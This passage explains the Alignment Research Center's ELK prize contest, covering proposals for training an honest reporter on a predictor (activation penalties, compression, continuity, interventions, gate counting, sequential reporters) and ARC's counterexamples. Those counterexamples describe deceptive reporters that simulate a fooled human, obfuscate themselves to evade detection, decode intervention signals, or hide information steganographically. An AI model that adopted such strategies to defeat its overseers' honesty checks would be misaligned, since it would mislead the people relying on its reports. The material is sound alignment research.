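In an even faster version of the shortcut, which Christiano and colleagues considered the most efficient, the reporter answers "yes" as soon as it is very unlikely that people will be confident that the diamond is gone. This works because people can answer the training questions confidently, so once the reporter has ruled out a confident "no," only "yes" is left.

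If the predictor trains a smaller model of its own while making a forecast, someone would also have to find an honest reporter for that inner model. Christiano and colleagues considered whether a rule that favors upstream variables might lead the outer reporter to search for an inner reporter that also reads upstream variables. They did not find this especially plausible, because searching for an inner reporter takes far more computation than using one to answer a question.

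### Counting activations

The contest rules listed the counterexample to the downstream penalty, so entrants had to find another difference between the reporters to exploit. One group of entries used how much of the predictor each reporter has to read. The Alignment Research Center credited these proposals to Bryan Chen, Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Hilton, Kevin Wang, Maria Shakhova and Thane Ruthenis, and noted that many entries combined several versions of the idea. In the first round, Hilton won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another, and Shakhova won $5,000.

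The simplest version charges the reporter for each activation it reads, however early or late the predictor computes it:

total loss = loss on answers + λ × number of activations read

The predicted video might be spread over thousands of activations, while only a handful record where the diamond is. A reporter that simulates someone watching the video would then receive a much larger penalty than one that looks up the diamond's location.

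This restriction can fail because the reporter can choose different activations for each input. On some inputs, fewer activations may be enough to determine what people will believe than to determine what is true. Suppose one activation records that the camera will play a recording of the safe diamond until morning, which is enough to determine what people will believe. To find out whether the diamond is safe, the reporter might have to read 30 activations that track the robber, the locks and the guard. The reporter that reads the fewest activations would read only the one about the recording and answer "yes." On inputs without tampering, it could still look up the diamond's state, so it might be honest most of the time but dishonest in the cases that matter.

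The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave prizes only to entries that required a new counterexample. The counterexample it had already listed assumed that people's beliefs can be easier to work out early, and the counterexample to these proposals assumes that those beliefs can depend on fewer activations. ARC said that the two were not technically the same but had an identical structure, and found it somewhat ambiguous whether an entry that failed because of the second deserved a prize. It rarely had to settle the question, because most of the proposals had other ingredients that required a more complex counterexample.

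### A reconstructor that must fail

Counting activations is crude, because one activation can carry much more information about the video than another. Some entrants proposed measuring that information with a reconstructor, a second model that sees the same activations as the reporter and tries to predict parts of the observations from them. The reporter pays a penalty if the reconstructor succeeds:

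total loss = loss on answers + λ × accuracy of the reconstructor

A reporter that reads enough of the forecast to simulate a viewer also gives the reconstructor enough information to recreate much of the scene. If the reporter reads only the diamond's location, the reconstructor could predict that a diamond appears on the pedestal, but not whether a guard walks past or how the light falls. The honest reporter still incurs some penalty, because the diamond's location usually affects the video.

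A reporter can again receive a smaller penalty for predicting what people will believe than for reporting the truth. Suppose an activation records only that nothing alarming will reach the camera. This is enough to predict that people will think the diamond is safe, but it is little help in predicting what the video will show. To find out what happened, a reporter might have to track the robber's movements through the building, and the activations it reads to do so would help the reconstructor predict shadows and opening doors. The honest reporter would then receive the larger penalty. The Alignment Research Center treated this as the same kind of borderline counterexample as the one against counting activations.

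The reconstructor does have one advantage over a plain count. It penalizes a human simulator that copies the whole video, even if the predictor stores the video compactly. To defeat the method, the breaker needs a predictor that represents what people will believe separately from most of what they will see.

### A fixed set of activations

Both counterexamples depend on the reporter being free to choose what to read after seeing the input. The developers could remove that freedom by limiting the reporter to a small set of activations for each question, with the same set used on every input. For the question about the diamond, the set might cover one region of space at one time, as it could in the Game of Life example. A probe that reads the same few neurons every time is one such reporter.

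The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor need not keep information about the same thing in the same place. It might keep a list of claims about the world in some internal language and add to the list as it infers new facts. The claim about the diamond could be the 12th entry on one input and the 4,031st on another, depending on which claims the predictor added before it. The position might also depend on unimportant details that make it practically random. No small, fixed set of positions would then reliably contain the answer.

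Unlike the earlier failures, this one can prevent the honest reporter from answering the training questions. The developers would at least notice a reporter that gets easy questions wrong. They might respond by letting it read more activations, but this could make matters worse. The predictor has to output the video in a standard format, so the video is likely to be in the same place every time even if the claims about the diamond are not. A limit loose enough to include the video would allow the human simulator while still excluding the direct translator.

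The developers could instead let the reporter search the list for the claim it needs. But the reporter would then again choose its activations separately for each input, and it could search for a claim about what people will believe whenever that takes less computation.

Some entries combined a restriction on reading with a change to the reporter's architecture, so that the reporter had to do much of its computation after reading only a small portion of the activations. A direct translator might already make progress with that portion, while a human simulator would first need the rest of the video. Whether this helps depends on how the portion is selected. A fixed portion may not contain the relevant facts, and a reporter that can select its own may pick one that reveals what people will believe.

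### Random subsets

In another version, the developers train many reporters and give each one a different random subset of the predictor's activations. They hope that some subsets will contain enough information for translation but too little for simulation. A reporter trained on such a subset would have to be honest to answer the training questions correctly. The Alignment Research Center thought that getting even one direct translator among the reporters would provide most of the value.

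This depends on which reporter needs more activations. In an invented example, each subset keeps any given activation with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Suppose that translation needs 50 particular activations. A subset contains all of them with probability

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%. If the developers train 1,000 reporters, about five will be able to translate.

Suppose also that simulation needs only two activations, and that ten separate pairs would do, perhaps because the predictor records in several places that the video will look normal. A subset contains both members of a given pair with probability 0.9² = 0.81, so it misses at least one with probability 0.19. It rules out simulation only if this happens for all ten pairs:

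0.19¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000006

Almost every subset therefore allows simulation. If none of the pairs overlaps with the 50 activations needed for translation, the probability that a subset allows translation but not simulation is about 0.005 × 0.00000006, or 1 in 3 billion. The five reporters that can translate can almost certainly also simulate, and their training does not force them to be honest.

If the requirements were the other way round, the method would work well:

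| | Translation needs 50 activations; simulation needs any one of ten pairs | Translation needs 2 activations; simulation needs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Subsets that allow translation | 0.5% | 81% |
| Subsets that allow simulation | More than 99.9999% | 0.5% |
| Subsets that allow translation but not simulation | About 1 in 3 billion | About 81% |

In the first case, useful subsets stay rare whatever the probability of keeping each activation. Lowering that probability produces more subsets that rule out simulation, but even fewer that allow translation. The best value is about 0.85, at which only about one subset in 1.2 billion is useful.

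The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) general counterexample has the same form. If human simulators depend on far fewer activations than direct translators, then with high probability every subset of activations that permits translation also permits simulation. The developers could choose which activations to drop in a cleverer way than independently at random, for instance by dropping related ones together. In the example, that would help if they could drop all ten pairs and keep the other 50 activations, but to do so they would have to know which activations reveal what people will believe. ARC thought such patterns might be quantitatively stronger but would fail to the same counterexamples.

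The developers also could not find the honest reporters by looking for answers on which most of the collection agrees. In its reply to a separate group of entries, the Alignment Research Center pointed out that if training favors certain human simulators, those simulators will also tend to benefit more from a rule that rewards agreement.

Other entrants proposed hiding parts of the input or other data at random. If a hidden part might contain a clue that shows people what is going on, a human simulator has to work out whether the clue is there before it can predict their answer. But a modified simulator could make its best guess about the hidden part, taking into account that the question would not be in the training data unless people were confident of the answer. Reasoning from incomplete observations can be harder, but the Alignment Research Center noted that any predictor working with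 them faces the same difficulty. If simulation starts out much simpler and faster than translation, the modified simulator can still be simpler and faster than translation.

### Compressing the predictor's state

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer proposed replacing the predictor's activations with a summary, and an anonymous entrant known as P separately did the same. P's proposals earned $10,000 in the first round, according to the Alignment Research Center.

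In the version that the Alignment Research Center analyzed, a compression model reads the predictor's whole state and produces a much smaller set of numbers, Z. The reporter sees only Z and has to answer a large set of questions, S, from it. Training can reward the compression model for making Z as small as possible:

total loss = loss on answers to S + λ × size of Z

Alternatively, it can penalize Z if another model can reconstruct the observations from it. The hope is that Z will keep what matters for honest answers and lose the details a reporter would need to predict people's beliefs. A reporter that cannot infer what people saw would have trouble working out when it could safely give a false answer.

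The compression model avoids the problem with a fixed set of activations because it can find a claim wherever the predictor stores it and put it in a standard place. It can also combine many activations into one number, which no method that only selects activations can do.

However, the compression model still has access to everything, including the forecast video. It can simulate a person, work out what that person would believe about each question in S, and encode only those beliefs. If S contains 20 yes-or-no questions, a definite answer to each fits into 20 bits in total, far too few to reconstruct a video. The reporter cannot simulate anyone and only reads off the answers, but they already contain every mistake a deceived person would make.

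Such a summary is also smaller than one that leaves the translation to the reporter, because Z would then have to include some of the predictor's own representation, such as the positions of many atoms, much of which means nothing to a person. A compression model could instead translate honestly before producing Z and pass on 20 true answers, but these take up no less space than 20 simulated ones, so the size penalty doesn't favor them. The problem has moved from the reporter to the compression model, which will translate or simulate depending, again, on which takes less computation or is easier to learn.

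The Alignment Research Center was less sure of this counterexample than of the others in the group. An ideal encoding of a person's beliefs depends on the probability of every combination of answers, and the simplest way to find these probabilities is to go through every possible world. This would be infeasible even with 100 yes-or-no questions, which have about 10³⁰ combinations. Compression therefore seems to make the task harder for a bad reporter.

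The compression model would need a way to approximate the ideal encoding with less computation. Such a way exists in some settings. For example, if a person's answers to different questions are independent, the model can encode them one at a time. ARC described the availability of such tricks as an additional pessimistic assumption. It expected that in practice the best compression model would do something like direct translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others. Such a model would be good enough for many purposes, but developers would still need to know whether it translated honestly when answering the question about the diamond.

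### Requiring continuous answers

The Alignment Research Center listed only one entrant under continuity, Sam Marks, who won the largest award of the first round. The continuity approach lets the reporter read all of the predictor's activations but penalizes it if its answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little.

Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it, and then takes the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and the time halves with each attempt after that. The camera catches the screen going up on the first nine attempts. On the tenth, the screen takes about 1/500 of a second and goes up entirely between two frames, so the video looks normal.

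The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, and the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone after both. The human simulator reports that it is gone after each of the first nine attempts but safe after the tenth. The answer jumps because a person has to reason backward from the video to the world. A small change in the world may cause only a small change in the video, but a small change in the video may correspond to a large change in the world. On a circular running track, for example, two points on either side of the starting line are close together, but a runner at one has run almost no distance and a runner at the other has run nearly a full lap.

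To turn this into a training method, the developers need a measure of how much the world has changed. The simplest is the distance between the predictor's activations on two inputs. With z and z′ for the two sets of activations, one possible penalty is the average of

|answer(z) − answer(z′)| / |z − z′|

over pairs of inputs for which z and z′ are close. The developers could restrict it to questions whose answers people expect to change smoothly, such as the position or orientation of an object. After the ninth attempt, the human simulator would place the diamond in the robber's bag, and after the tenth it would place it back on the pedestal. The direct translator would give nearly the same position both times.

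The Alignment Research Center replied that similar activations can represent different worlds. The predictor might describe the world in sentences, in which case adding the word "not" would barely change its activations but would reverse their meaning. The table compares the reporters' answers to "Is the diamond in the room?" for the screen example and for an invented pair of this kind, in which tampering makes the video look the same whether or not the diamond is there.

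| Two nearly identical states of the predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The screen goes up just slowly enough to see; the screen goes up just too fast to see | No; no | No; yes |
| "The robber took the diamond"; "The robber did not take the diamond" | No; yes | Yes; yes |

The penalty applies to the human simulator in the first row and to the direct translator in the second. If the predictor has many pairs like the second, training will favor the simulator. The listed features of a hard case did not include this kind of representation, so the breaker had to add it as a new assumption.

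The builder could train the predictor to learn a smoother representation, in which small changes in the activations always lead to small changes in the observations or in how the scene develops. This conflicts with the rule against changing how the predictor is trained, and it is unclear whether such a representation exists in general. A more direct objection is that the world is not always smooth. A slight change in a ball's momentum can determine whether it clears a ledge, and therefore where it is a few seconds later. A penalty on how fast answers change would therefore penalize many honest answers. The Alignment Research Center knew of no definition of continuity under which the direct translator was reliably more continuous than the human simulator.

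## Contest proposals that examine or alter the model's computation

Limits on what a reporter can read don't restrict how it uses the activations it gets. Other entrants proposed examining the reporter's computation, or altering the predictor's activations to see how the reporter's answers changed. These methods are closer to what interpretability researchers do with a trained network.

### Recognizing a human simulator

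A human simulator has to make much the same inferences as a person. Several entrants therefore proposed training a separate model only to predict human judgments and penalizing any reporter that resembles it. The Alignment Research Center described three ways to measure the resemblance. An auxiliary model could try to predict what people will do from the reporter's activations. Developers could measure how much they have to alter the reporter before it predicts people well. Or they could compare the structure of the two models directly.

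An honest reporter also predicts human answers correctly on the training questions, so the penalty has to depend on something other than those predictions. The auxiliary model could predict how unsure people say they are, or what they answer when they are unsure, since the training data leave those answers out.

total loss = loss on answers + λ × how much the reporter helps to predict people

ARC replied that a human simulator can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that it gives the same answers but is hard to adapt to another task. In the extreme case, the obfuscation could use indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that hides which of several equivalent programs was the original. ARC noted that researchers widely considered this technique plausible, and thought that simpler obfuscation would defeat each of the concrete proposals.

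In an invented example, predicting people's hesitations takes 1,000 units of computation from scratch but only 50 with the help of an ordinary human simulator, so the penalty applies to that simulator. If recovering the human model from an obfuscated simulator takes 5,000 units, the auxiliary model uses less computation by starting from scratch, and the reporter gets no penalty. Obfuscation makes the reporter larger and slower, but in ARC's hard case translation can require a reporter that is far larger and slower than that, so the obfuscated simulator can still have the lower loss.

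An entrant who did not win a prize described a related method in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's prize announcement. The method adds a second reporter that is deliberately trained to be a human simulator. Training penalizes this second reporter for reporting that the diamond is gone when people would have believed it was still there. Training then penalizes the real reporter for using a similar amount of computation to the second. A human simulator is even easier to disguise under this method, because it can change how much computation it uses by adding steps that do nothing.

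ARC's argument shows that a disguised simulator could exist, but it doesn't show that gradient descent would find one. Cryptographic obfuscation produces very large, slow programs, which gradient descent seems unlikely to reach through small adjustments to a network. Cruder disguises are a more realistic concern, because if training penalizes visible resemblance, each small change that makes the resemblance harder to see lowers the penalty.

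### Reporters that fit only one predictor

The ELK report proposed a different structural test, a penalty on reporters that work with many predictors. A human simulator can avoid the penalty by checking which predictor it has and working with only that one. Two contest entries extended the penalty to any reporter that developers could easily transform into one that works with many predictors, for example by removing this check. The Alignment Research Center again raised obfuscation as an objection. If the check is thoroughly mixed up with the rest of the reporter, removing it could be as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch.

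Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, and a co-author published a more precise version in March 2022, shortly after the contest results. They measured a model by the number of logic gates needed to build it as a circuit. A circuit has no loops, so each step of a computation needs its own gates, and the count penalizes slow reporters as well as complicated ones. They then added the number of gates needed to specify the predictor once the reporter is known. A translator should reveal much about its predictor, while a human simulator reveals little more than that the predictor contains a model of people.

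If c counts gates, f is the reporter, M is the predictor and M′ is the smallest predictor with which f answers the training questions correctly, the total is approximately

c(f) + c(M) − c(M′)

Since c(M) is the same for every reporter, training compares c(f) − c(M′). The direct translator does almost none of the inference itself, so the smallest predictor that works with it is roughly the real one. The human simulator needs only the part of the predictor that models people, H. Writing T for the translator and S for the simulator, the translator therefore wins if

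c(T) < c(S) + c(M) − c(H)

Without the extra term, it would have to be smaller than the simulator. The table uses invented sizes, in millions of gates, for a 100-million-gate predictor that contains a 10-million-gate human model.

| Reporter | Size of reporter | Smallest predictor that works | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| Human simulator | 30 | 10 | 20 |
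| Simulator that checks 50 million of the predictor's gates | Slightly over 80 | 60 | Slightly over 20 |
| Simulator with a 5-million-gate check that identifies the whole predictor | 35 | 100 | −65 |

The translator beats the ordinary simulator despite being almost four times as large. Memorizing the predictor no longer helps the simulator, because each gate it checks adds one gate to the reporter and one to the smallest predictor that works. The difference between their sizes therefore stays the same, apart from some overhead.

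A simulator could also check only the predictor's size and give nonsense for any smaller predictor. This would defeat the ELK report's version of the penalty, which depended on the size of the smallest predictor that worked. It does not help the simulator under the full definition, because knowing a predictor's size does little to specify the predictor. The approximation above is vulnerable, so Hubinger and the co-author added random gates to smaller predictors so that a reporter cannot detect their true size.

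The last row of the table shows the remaining danger, a short check that identifies the whole predictor. Such a check would have to determine most of the predictor's gates while looking at few of them. Its description also could not be simpler than that of the part of the predictor it identifies. Otherwise "the smallest circuit that passes this check" would describe that part more simply, which would contradict Hubinger and the co-author's assumption that training had already found the simplest predictor that fit the data. They thought such a check was hard to construct but could not rule it out. Their score also fails if translation takes far more gates than the predictor. With a translator of 200 million gates, the difference would be 100, and the ordinary simulator would win.

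Hubinger had also pointed out earlier that a strong enough preference for fast reporters selects a table of memorized answers. The new term discourages memorizing, since a reporter that memorizes something no longer has to extract it from the predictor. Hubinger and the co-author had found none of the contest entries much more compelling than counting gates, and they presented their score as an improvement on that method, not as a solution.

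Christiano gave feedback on this work, and ARC expressed a similar hope in a discussion with the alignment researcher Abram Demski. ARC did not think translation could be arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor, so learning a predictor and its translator together might be only slightly harder than learning the predictor alone.

### Changing the predictor's state

Demski's contest entry was the only prize winner in its category. In it, developers test a reporter by changing the predictor's state and checking whether the reporter's answers still make sense together. Demski explained the reasoning behind the entry in *ELK Thought Dump* (February 2022).

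A computer model of a hurricane corresponds to the real storm partly because changing the air pressure at one point has the same effects in both. Researchers might therefore look inside the predictor for a computation that responds to changes the way the human model of a hurricane does. Demski thought this would fail because a predictor also reasons backward. A new observation can change what it infers about the past, so causes in the computation need not match causes in the world. He proposed using the reporter to translate the change as well as the answers.

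The Alignment Research Center described the method in five steps:

1. A person questions the reporter about a training example.
2. The person, or a random process, chooses a supposition of the form "what if the answer to question Q had been A?"
3. The developers find the smallest change to the predictor's activations that makes the reporter answer A to Q.
4. They recompute everything downstream of that change.
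5. The reporter answers other questions about the new state, and the person judges whether the answers are plausible.

In Demski's version, the reporter itself proposes the change. It must then answer each question separately, without being told what the supposition was.

In an invented example, the original video shows a quiet room, and the supposition is that a robber entered at minute 1. For a direct translator, the smallest change might be to alter the activations that record who is in the room. After the recomputation, the robber crosses the floor, breaks the glass and takes the diamond, and the reporter describes this. A human simulator's answers depend only on the video, so the smallest change is to edit the frames for minute 1 to show a robber. The predictor computes later frames from its model of the room, not from earlier frames, so they still show a quiet room. The simulator then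 reports that a robber came in and immediately vanished.

People may also misjudge plausibility, because the predictor can understand causes that they do not. Demski suggested averaging the penalty over the causal theories people consider possible, weighting each by how likely they think it is. A reporter whose account fits only very unlikely theories would still score poorly.

ARC's first objection was to the third step. Making the right change is much easier if each answer depends on a fixed set of variables, but ARC's reply to the fixed-activation proposals applies here too. Without fixed locations, developers need another way to define the right change, such as the change that alters the fewest activations. ARC did not think any available definition worked.

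### The altered signal

ARC's main counterexample is a reporter that can tell when developers have intervened. It treats one fixed part of the predictor's computation as a signal. On ordinary inputs the signal looks normal, and the reporter simulates a human. If the signal looks altered, the reporter reads the alteration as a description of the supposition:

```
bad_reporter(activations, video, question):
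    signal = read_fixed_part(activations)
    if signal looks normal:
        return human_answer(video, question)
    supposition = decode(signal)
    return human_answer(video, question, supposition)
```

Suppose the signal normally consists of eight zeros, and a one in the third position means "a robber entered at minute 1." The developers search for the smallest change that makes the reporter output "a robber entered." The search selects the coded message because it requires changing only the third number, whereas a realistic change to the predictor's model of the room might involve thousands of activations.

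The developers then recompute everything downstream. If the signal has little effect on the forecast, the video still shows a quiet room. The reporter decodes the message and simulates a person who sees this video and supposes that a robber entered. That person might conclude that the robber tampered with the camera and took the diamond. The reporter gives those answers, and the judge finds them plausible because a person would say the same under that supposition. On an ordinary input with undetectable tampering, the signal is normal and the reporter says the diamond is safe.

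Demski described nearly the same counterexample in *ELK Thought Dump* and noticed that the bad reporter always reads its instructions from the same place, whatever the question. He asked whether developers could use this pattern to detect it. A reporter could avoid the pattern by spreading the instructions over many places or changing their location from one input to the next. Penalizing reporters for reading from fixed locations would also conflict with the contest entries that required the reporter to read a fixed set of activations.

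A builder could instead add random noise to the predictor's state after the change to try to destroy the message. The reporter can counter this by storing several copies. If noise corrupts each copy independently with probability 0.1, and the reporter uses the majority reading of five copies, it misreads the message less than 1% of the time. Storing five copies may still require a much smaller change to the state than adding a realistic robber. Noise could also disturb the direct translator's answers, since it alters the information that the translator reads.

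Another repair is to have one reporter make the change and a separately trained reporter answer the questions. The second reporter could not read the first one's code unless training led both to similar codes or the second learned to decipher the first's. Developers could also compress the predictor's state before asking the questions, which should remove a message unrelated to the vault. The reporter would then have to hide the message in something that affects the forecast. These repairs make cheating harder but do not rule it out.

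### How interpretability researchers use interventions

Interpretability researchers also change activations to test an explanation. In an interchange intervention, they run a model on two inputs and copy the activations that are thought to represent a fact from one run into the other. If the explanation is right, the model's output should change as though the fact had changed. For example, researchers could copy the activations for "a robber is at the door" into a run with no robber and check whether the predictor forecasts a break-in. Lindsey and colleagues used a similar test to check their explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds.

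Tom McGrath, an interpretability researcher who had studied AlphaZero's chess concepts, thought work on ELK had often reinvented existing methods. He cited interventions and sparse probing, which looks for a fact in a small number of activations, as examples. He did not find most of the proposed solutions particularly useful, and recommended making the central problem part of a workable research program.

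An interchange intervention measures the effect on the model's own output, which the researcher's explanation does not control. Demski's method instead measures the effect on the reporter's answers, and training can adapt the reporter to give whatever answers score well. In the example above, the coded signal would fail an interchange test because changing it makes the reporter answer that there is a robber while the predictor still predicts a quiet room.

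Developers could add this test to Demski's method by requiring the forecast to change in the expected way. This would help when a theft is visible, but not after undetectable tampering, because the correct forecast is then the same whether or not the diamond is there. A bad reporter could also propose a larger change that makes the whole video show a robbery, and then answer by simulating someone who watches it. A penalty on the size of the change would discourage this, but the better answers might outweigh the penalty.

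### Narrower and broader targets

Some researchers who published their ideas separately also disagreed about how much an ELK method should extract. In *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* (February 2022), Wentworth mostly set aside questions in natural language because he thought they were harder than the rest of the problem combined and not very central to it, according to a passage quoted in *ELK Thought Dump*. He focused on whether there was a screen in front of the camera, and expected his approaches to extend to other actions that disconnect the sensors from the things people care about. Answering that question would be enough to reject a dangerous plan for the SmartVault, but it would give Demski's method fewer answers to compare, and that method judges a reporter by how well many answers fit together.

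Demski wanted the predictor to reveal everything people might want to know, so he needed a definition of knowledge. He started from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that someone knows a fact only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Demski interpreted these conditions in terms of correlation, because interpreting them in terms of interventions gives the wrong result in some cases. If a predictor sees someone push the first domino in a row, it knows that the last one will fall. But if someone intervened to hold up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, so it would not count as knowing under a definition based on interventions.

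This led him to a second proposal, in which the reporter's answer to question X is

P_human(X | complete record of the predictor's computation)

The proposed reporter would answer with the probability that a person would reach by reasoning perfectly from everything the predictor computed. Demski called the proposal a bit absurd, since it amounts to asking people to look at the predictor and see what they can figure out. Its advantage is that if people could have good reason to trust another reporter, perfect reasoning would already take that reporter's answers into account. The proposal gives other methods a target to approximate, but no practical way to compute the answers.

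### Rewarding informative answers

A human simulator gives the same answers about any two plans that lead to the same video, even if only one keeps the diamond safe. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's state.

The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter can vary its answers at random. Suppose a person who sees a flicker in the video would put the chance of tampering at 30%. The reporter can use an arbitrary number from the predictor's activations as a source of randomness and report tampering on 30% of such inputs. Each answer is believable and depends on the predictor's state, but it gives no information about whether tampering took place.

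The largest family of prize-winning proposals tried to reward useful variation. ARC listed 15 individuals and one team of three in this family. Their methods train an auxiliary AI on some task with the help of the reporter's answers, and reward the reporter for how much it helps. In the most common version, the auxiliary AI has to guess the predictor's activations:

total loss = loss on answers − λ × improvement in the auxiliary AI's guesses

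Other versions had the auxiliary AI predict future observations, tamper with sensors, or defend them from tampering. A direct translator should help because it passes on, in a simple form, what the predictor has inferred. Random answers should help much less if the auxiliary AI has limited computing power, since it might not be able to work out which activations produced them.

### Information hidden in the answers

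A reporter can also help by hiding information in the wording of its answers, which is called steganography. If it can phrase each answer in eight equally acceptable ways, its choice of phrasing carries three bits, and 20 answers carry 60. These bits can describe activations unrelated to the questions.

The content of an answer can carry a message too, if people are unsure what the answer should be. Suppose the honest answer to some question is "yes" 95% of the time. On average, an honest answer carries

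−0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

A reporter that says "yes" or "no" according to a code can send a full bit of information. ARC thought such channels were essentially always available, so proposals that did nothing to block them received only honorable mentions.

The prize winners blocked the simple channels by removing differences in wording or asking questions with few possible answers, and by requiring consistent answers so that the reporter could not choose each one freely. The reporter then has to encode its message in a complete, believable account of the world. If 1,024 accounts fit the video and people find them equally likely, the reporter can send ten bits by choosing one. Honest accounts carry ten bits only if all 1,024 situations really occur equally often.

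ARC was not sure that a reporter could always do this with a reasonable amount of computation, so its counterexample assumes cases in which it can. One such case is a fact unconnected to anything else, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers can avoid asking about the moon, but if a person suspects tampering, the video may leave many relevant details open, such as who did it, when, or whether it happened at all. The reporter can use each of these details to send information. ARC considered the existence of such cases a substantial new assumption and awarded prizes to the proposals that it needed this assumption to counter.

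### Notes in human language

Hoagy Cunningham, one of the winners in this family, developed his entry further in *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* (March 2022). In his version, the same AI writes and uses the notes. While it simulates the results of a plan, it periodically has to turn its internal state into text, images or video. A separate model called the Synonymizer rewrites this material in a different form with the same meaning, which would destroy any code based on word choice. The AI then has to continue from the rewritten version.

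Cunningham agreed that hidden information was the proposal's biggest flaw and offered an answer to ARC's harder counterexample. Developers could train several systems from different starting points and have them exchange notes during training. All of them would learn the ordinary meaning of the notes, but one system's private code would look like nonsense to another. He expected the systems to learn each other's codes eventually, so the exchange would reduce the hidden information but not eliminate it.

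He also considered plans that human language cannot describe. For these, he proposed giving the system a few extra bits with no assigned meaning, which it would probably use for the most important things it could not put into words. Interpretability researchers could then study those few bits instead of the whole network. This is appealing, but a bit's meaning might depend on everything else in the network.

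Cunningham worried that the notes might lose so much detail that the system would plan poorly whenever it used them. Its behavior at those times would then be a poor guide to how it acts at full ability. His method also changes how the main system plans, so it may be less competitive than one that doesn't change the predictor.

The Alignment Research Center discussed a related method that offloads part of the predictor's computation. The reporter translates the predictor's state into human terms, a separate AI draws inferences from that description, and the reporter translates the results back. A human simulator saves no computation this way, because it has already made the human inferences itself. But the reporter could describe an imaginary room containing a computer that runs whatever calculation the predictor needs. The other AI would then carry out that calculation to infer what happens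 in the room, and its conclusions would have almost no connection to the real vault.

Making the answers useful to a person does not help either. Someone who hears that the diamond is safe will correctly expect a normal video, even after undetectable tampering. The human simulator's answers describe a world that works as the person expects, so they can be more useful than the truth for predicting the video.

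### A sequence of reporters

Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas won prizes for proposals that train reporters in stages. Developers train a sequence of predictors M₁, M₂, …, M_N, each slightly more complex than the one before, and a corresponding sequence of reporters R₁, R₂, …, R_N. Translation may be the simplest way to answer questions about M₁. For each later reporter, developers penalize its difference from the previous reporter rather than its total complexity.

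In an invented example, translation for the final predictor has a complexity of 1,000, and human simulation has a complexity of 100. A single penalty on complexity would select the simulator. If the developers reach the final predictor in 50 equal steps, each update to the translator adds only 20, while switching to simulation at any step would add 100, so the reporter stays honest throughout. The Alignment Research Center compared this to a common view among machine learning researchers that small updates will be enough to keep a system honest if it is honest early in training.

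ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a fundamentally different way of predicting. In its Game of Life example, one way of predicting tracks cells and another tracks gliders, and there may be nothing in between. The predictor can still change gradually, by averaging the two forecasts and slowly increasing the weight w of the new one:

forecast = (1 − w) × old forecast + w × new forecast

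The reporter cannot adapt as gradually. While w is tiny, the reporter can ignore the new method of prediction with little effect on its answers. Once the new method matters, a direct translator needs a second translation, which might add 300 to its complexity at once, while adding a human simulator for the new method adds only 100. Training is then likely to produce a reporter that translates facts the predictor represents in the old way and simulates a human for the rest. Such a reporter could pass many tests of honesty and still give wrong answers about the diamond.

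A builder could hope that the predictor learns to translate between its two methods, for instance by using gliders for most of the grid and cells where it needs more detail. The reporter could then reuse this translation. ARC replied that the predictor might forecast better if the same resources went to the new method until it replaced the old one. The proposal depends less on the number of steps than on how often this happens in real networks, which is an empirical question.

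The counterexample is also relevant to Christiano's later hope of updating the reporter after each step of gradient descent. A small change to the predictor's parameters can introduce a way of predicting that eventually requires a large addition to the reporter.

### What the counterexamples have in common

Nearly all of these counterexamples start with a human simulator that is much simpler and faster than translation, and add something that satisfies the new test. The addition may be a disguise, a coded signal or a scheme for hiding information. If simulation costs S, the addition costs E and translation costs T, the bad reporter has the advantage when

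S + E < T

In ARC's hard case, T grows with the predictor while S stays fixed, so a test defeats the counterexample only if E also grows. Counting gates can partly achieve this, because a simulator needs another gate for each predictor gate it checks directly. Nobody has measured S or T in a real network, where even a modest increase in E might be enough to favor the translator.

Obfuscation and the coded signal also depend on including the test in the training loss, because otherwise training does not reward a simulator for disguising itself or learning a code for interventions. Developers could therefore save Demski's method or a test for resemblance for a final audit and discard any reporter that failed. They would still need a way to train an honest reporter, and retraining until one passed would again select for reporters that can pass the test without being honest.

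## Mechanistic anomaly detection

The contest entries kept the reporter and looked for a test that only an honest one could pass. Over the rest of 2022, ARC turned to the predictor itself and asked whether, when it forecasts a video of a safe diamond, the internal reason is the same as in cases that people have already checked. Christiano described this method in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* and reported that ARC had shifted almost entirely to this research.

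### Origins in the ELK report

The idea goes back to two passages late in the ELK report. One, on the "reasons" for consistency, describes an approach that ARC said was probably the one it was most excited about, though it admitted the idea was vague. People have many beliefs about how facts fit together, such as that an object usually falls when someone lets go of it. The direct translator and the human simulator both give answers that fit these beliefs, but for different reasons. The direct translator's answers fit because they expose structure inside the predictor that corresponds to the expected relationships. The human simulator's answers fit because it searches for a consistent story that matches the video.

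To use this difference, ARC needed to define a reason. It first treated a reason as a way of verifying that the answers will probably be consistent. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to still be there after 11. Developers could verify that the answers fit this expectation by running the whole model on many inputs, which ARC called the "just because" reason. But if one neuron represents the diamond's presence at 10 minutes and another its presence at 11, a large weight between them is a much simpler reason. Developers could then train a reporter together with a reason, and prefer reasons that are simple or that rely on facts about the predictor.

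The other passage is an appendix on "narrow" elicitation, which limits ELK to plain questions that people already understand. ARC wrote that its core interest was the causal history behind a scene that looks safe. People who watch the SmartVault's video assume that the diamond stayed where it was, light from it reached the camera, and the camera recorded it. A method has to distinguish this history from any other that would produce the same video, such as one involving a fake diamond, a moving picture in front of the lens, or data that never came from the camera. It does not have to describe what happened instead. If a thief used a technology that nobody understands, ARC would accept the answer that the video looks normal by chance.

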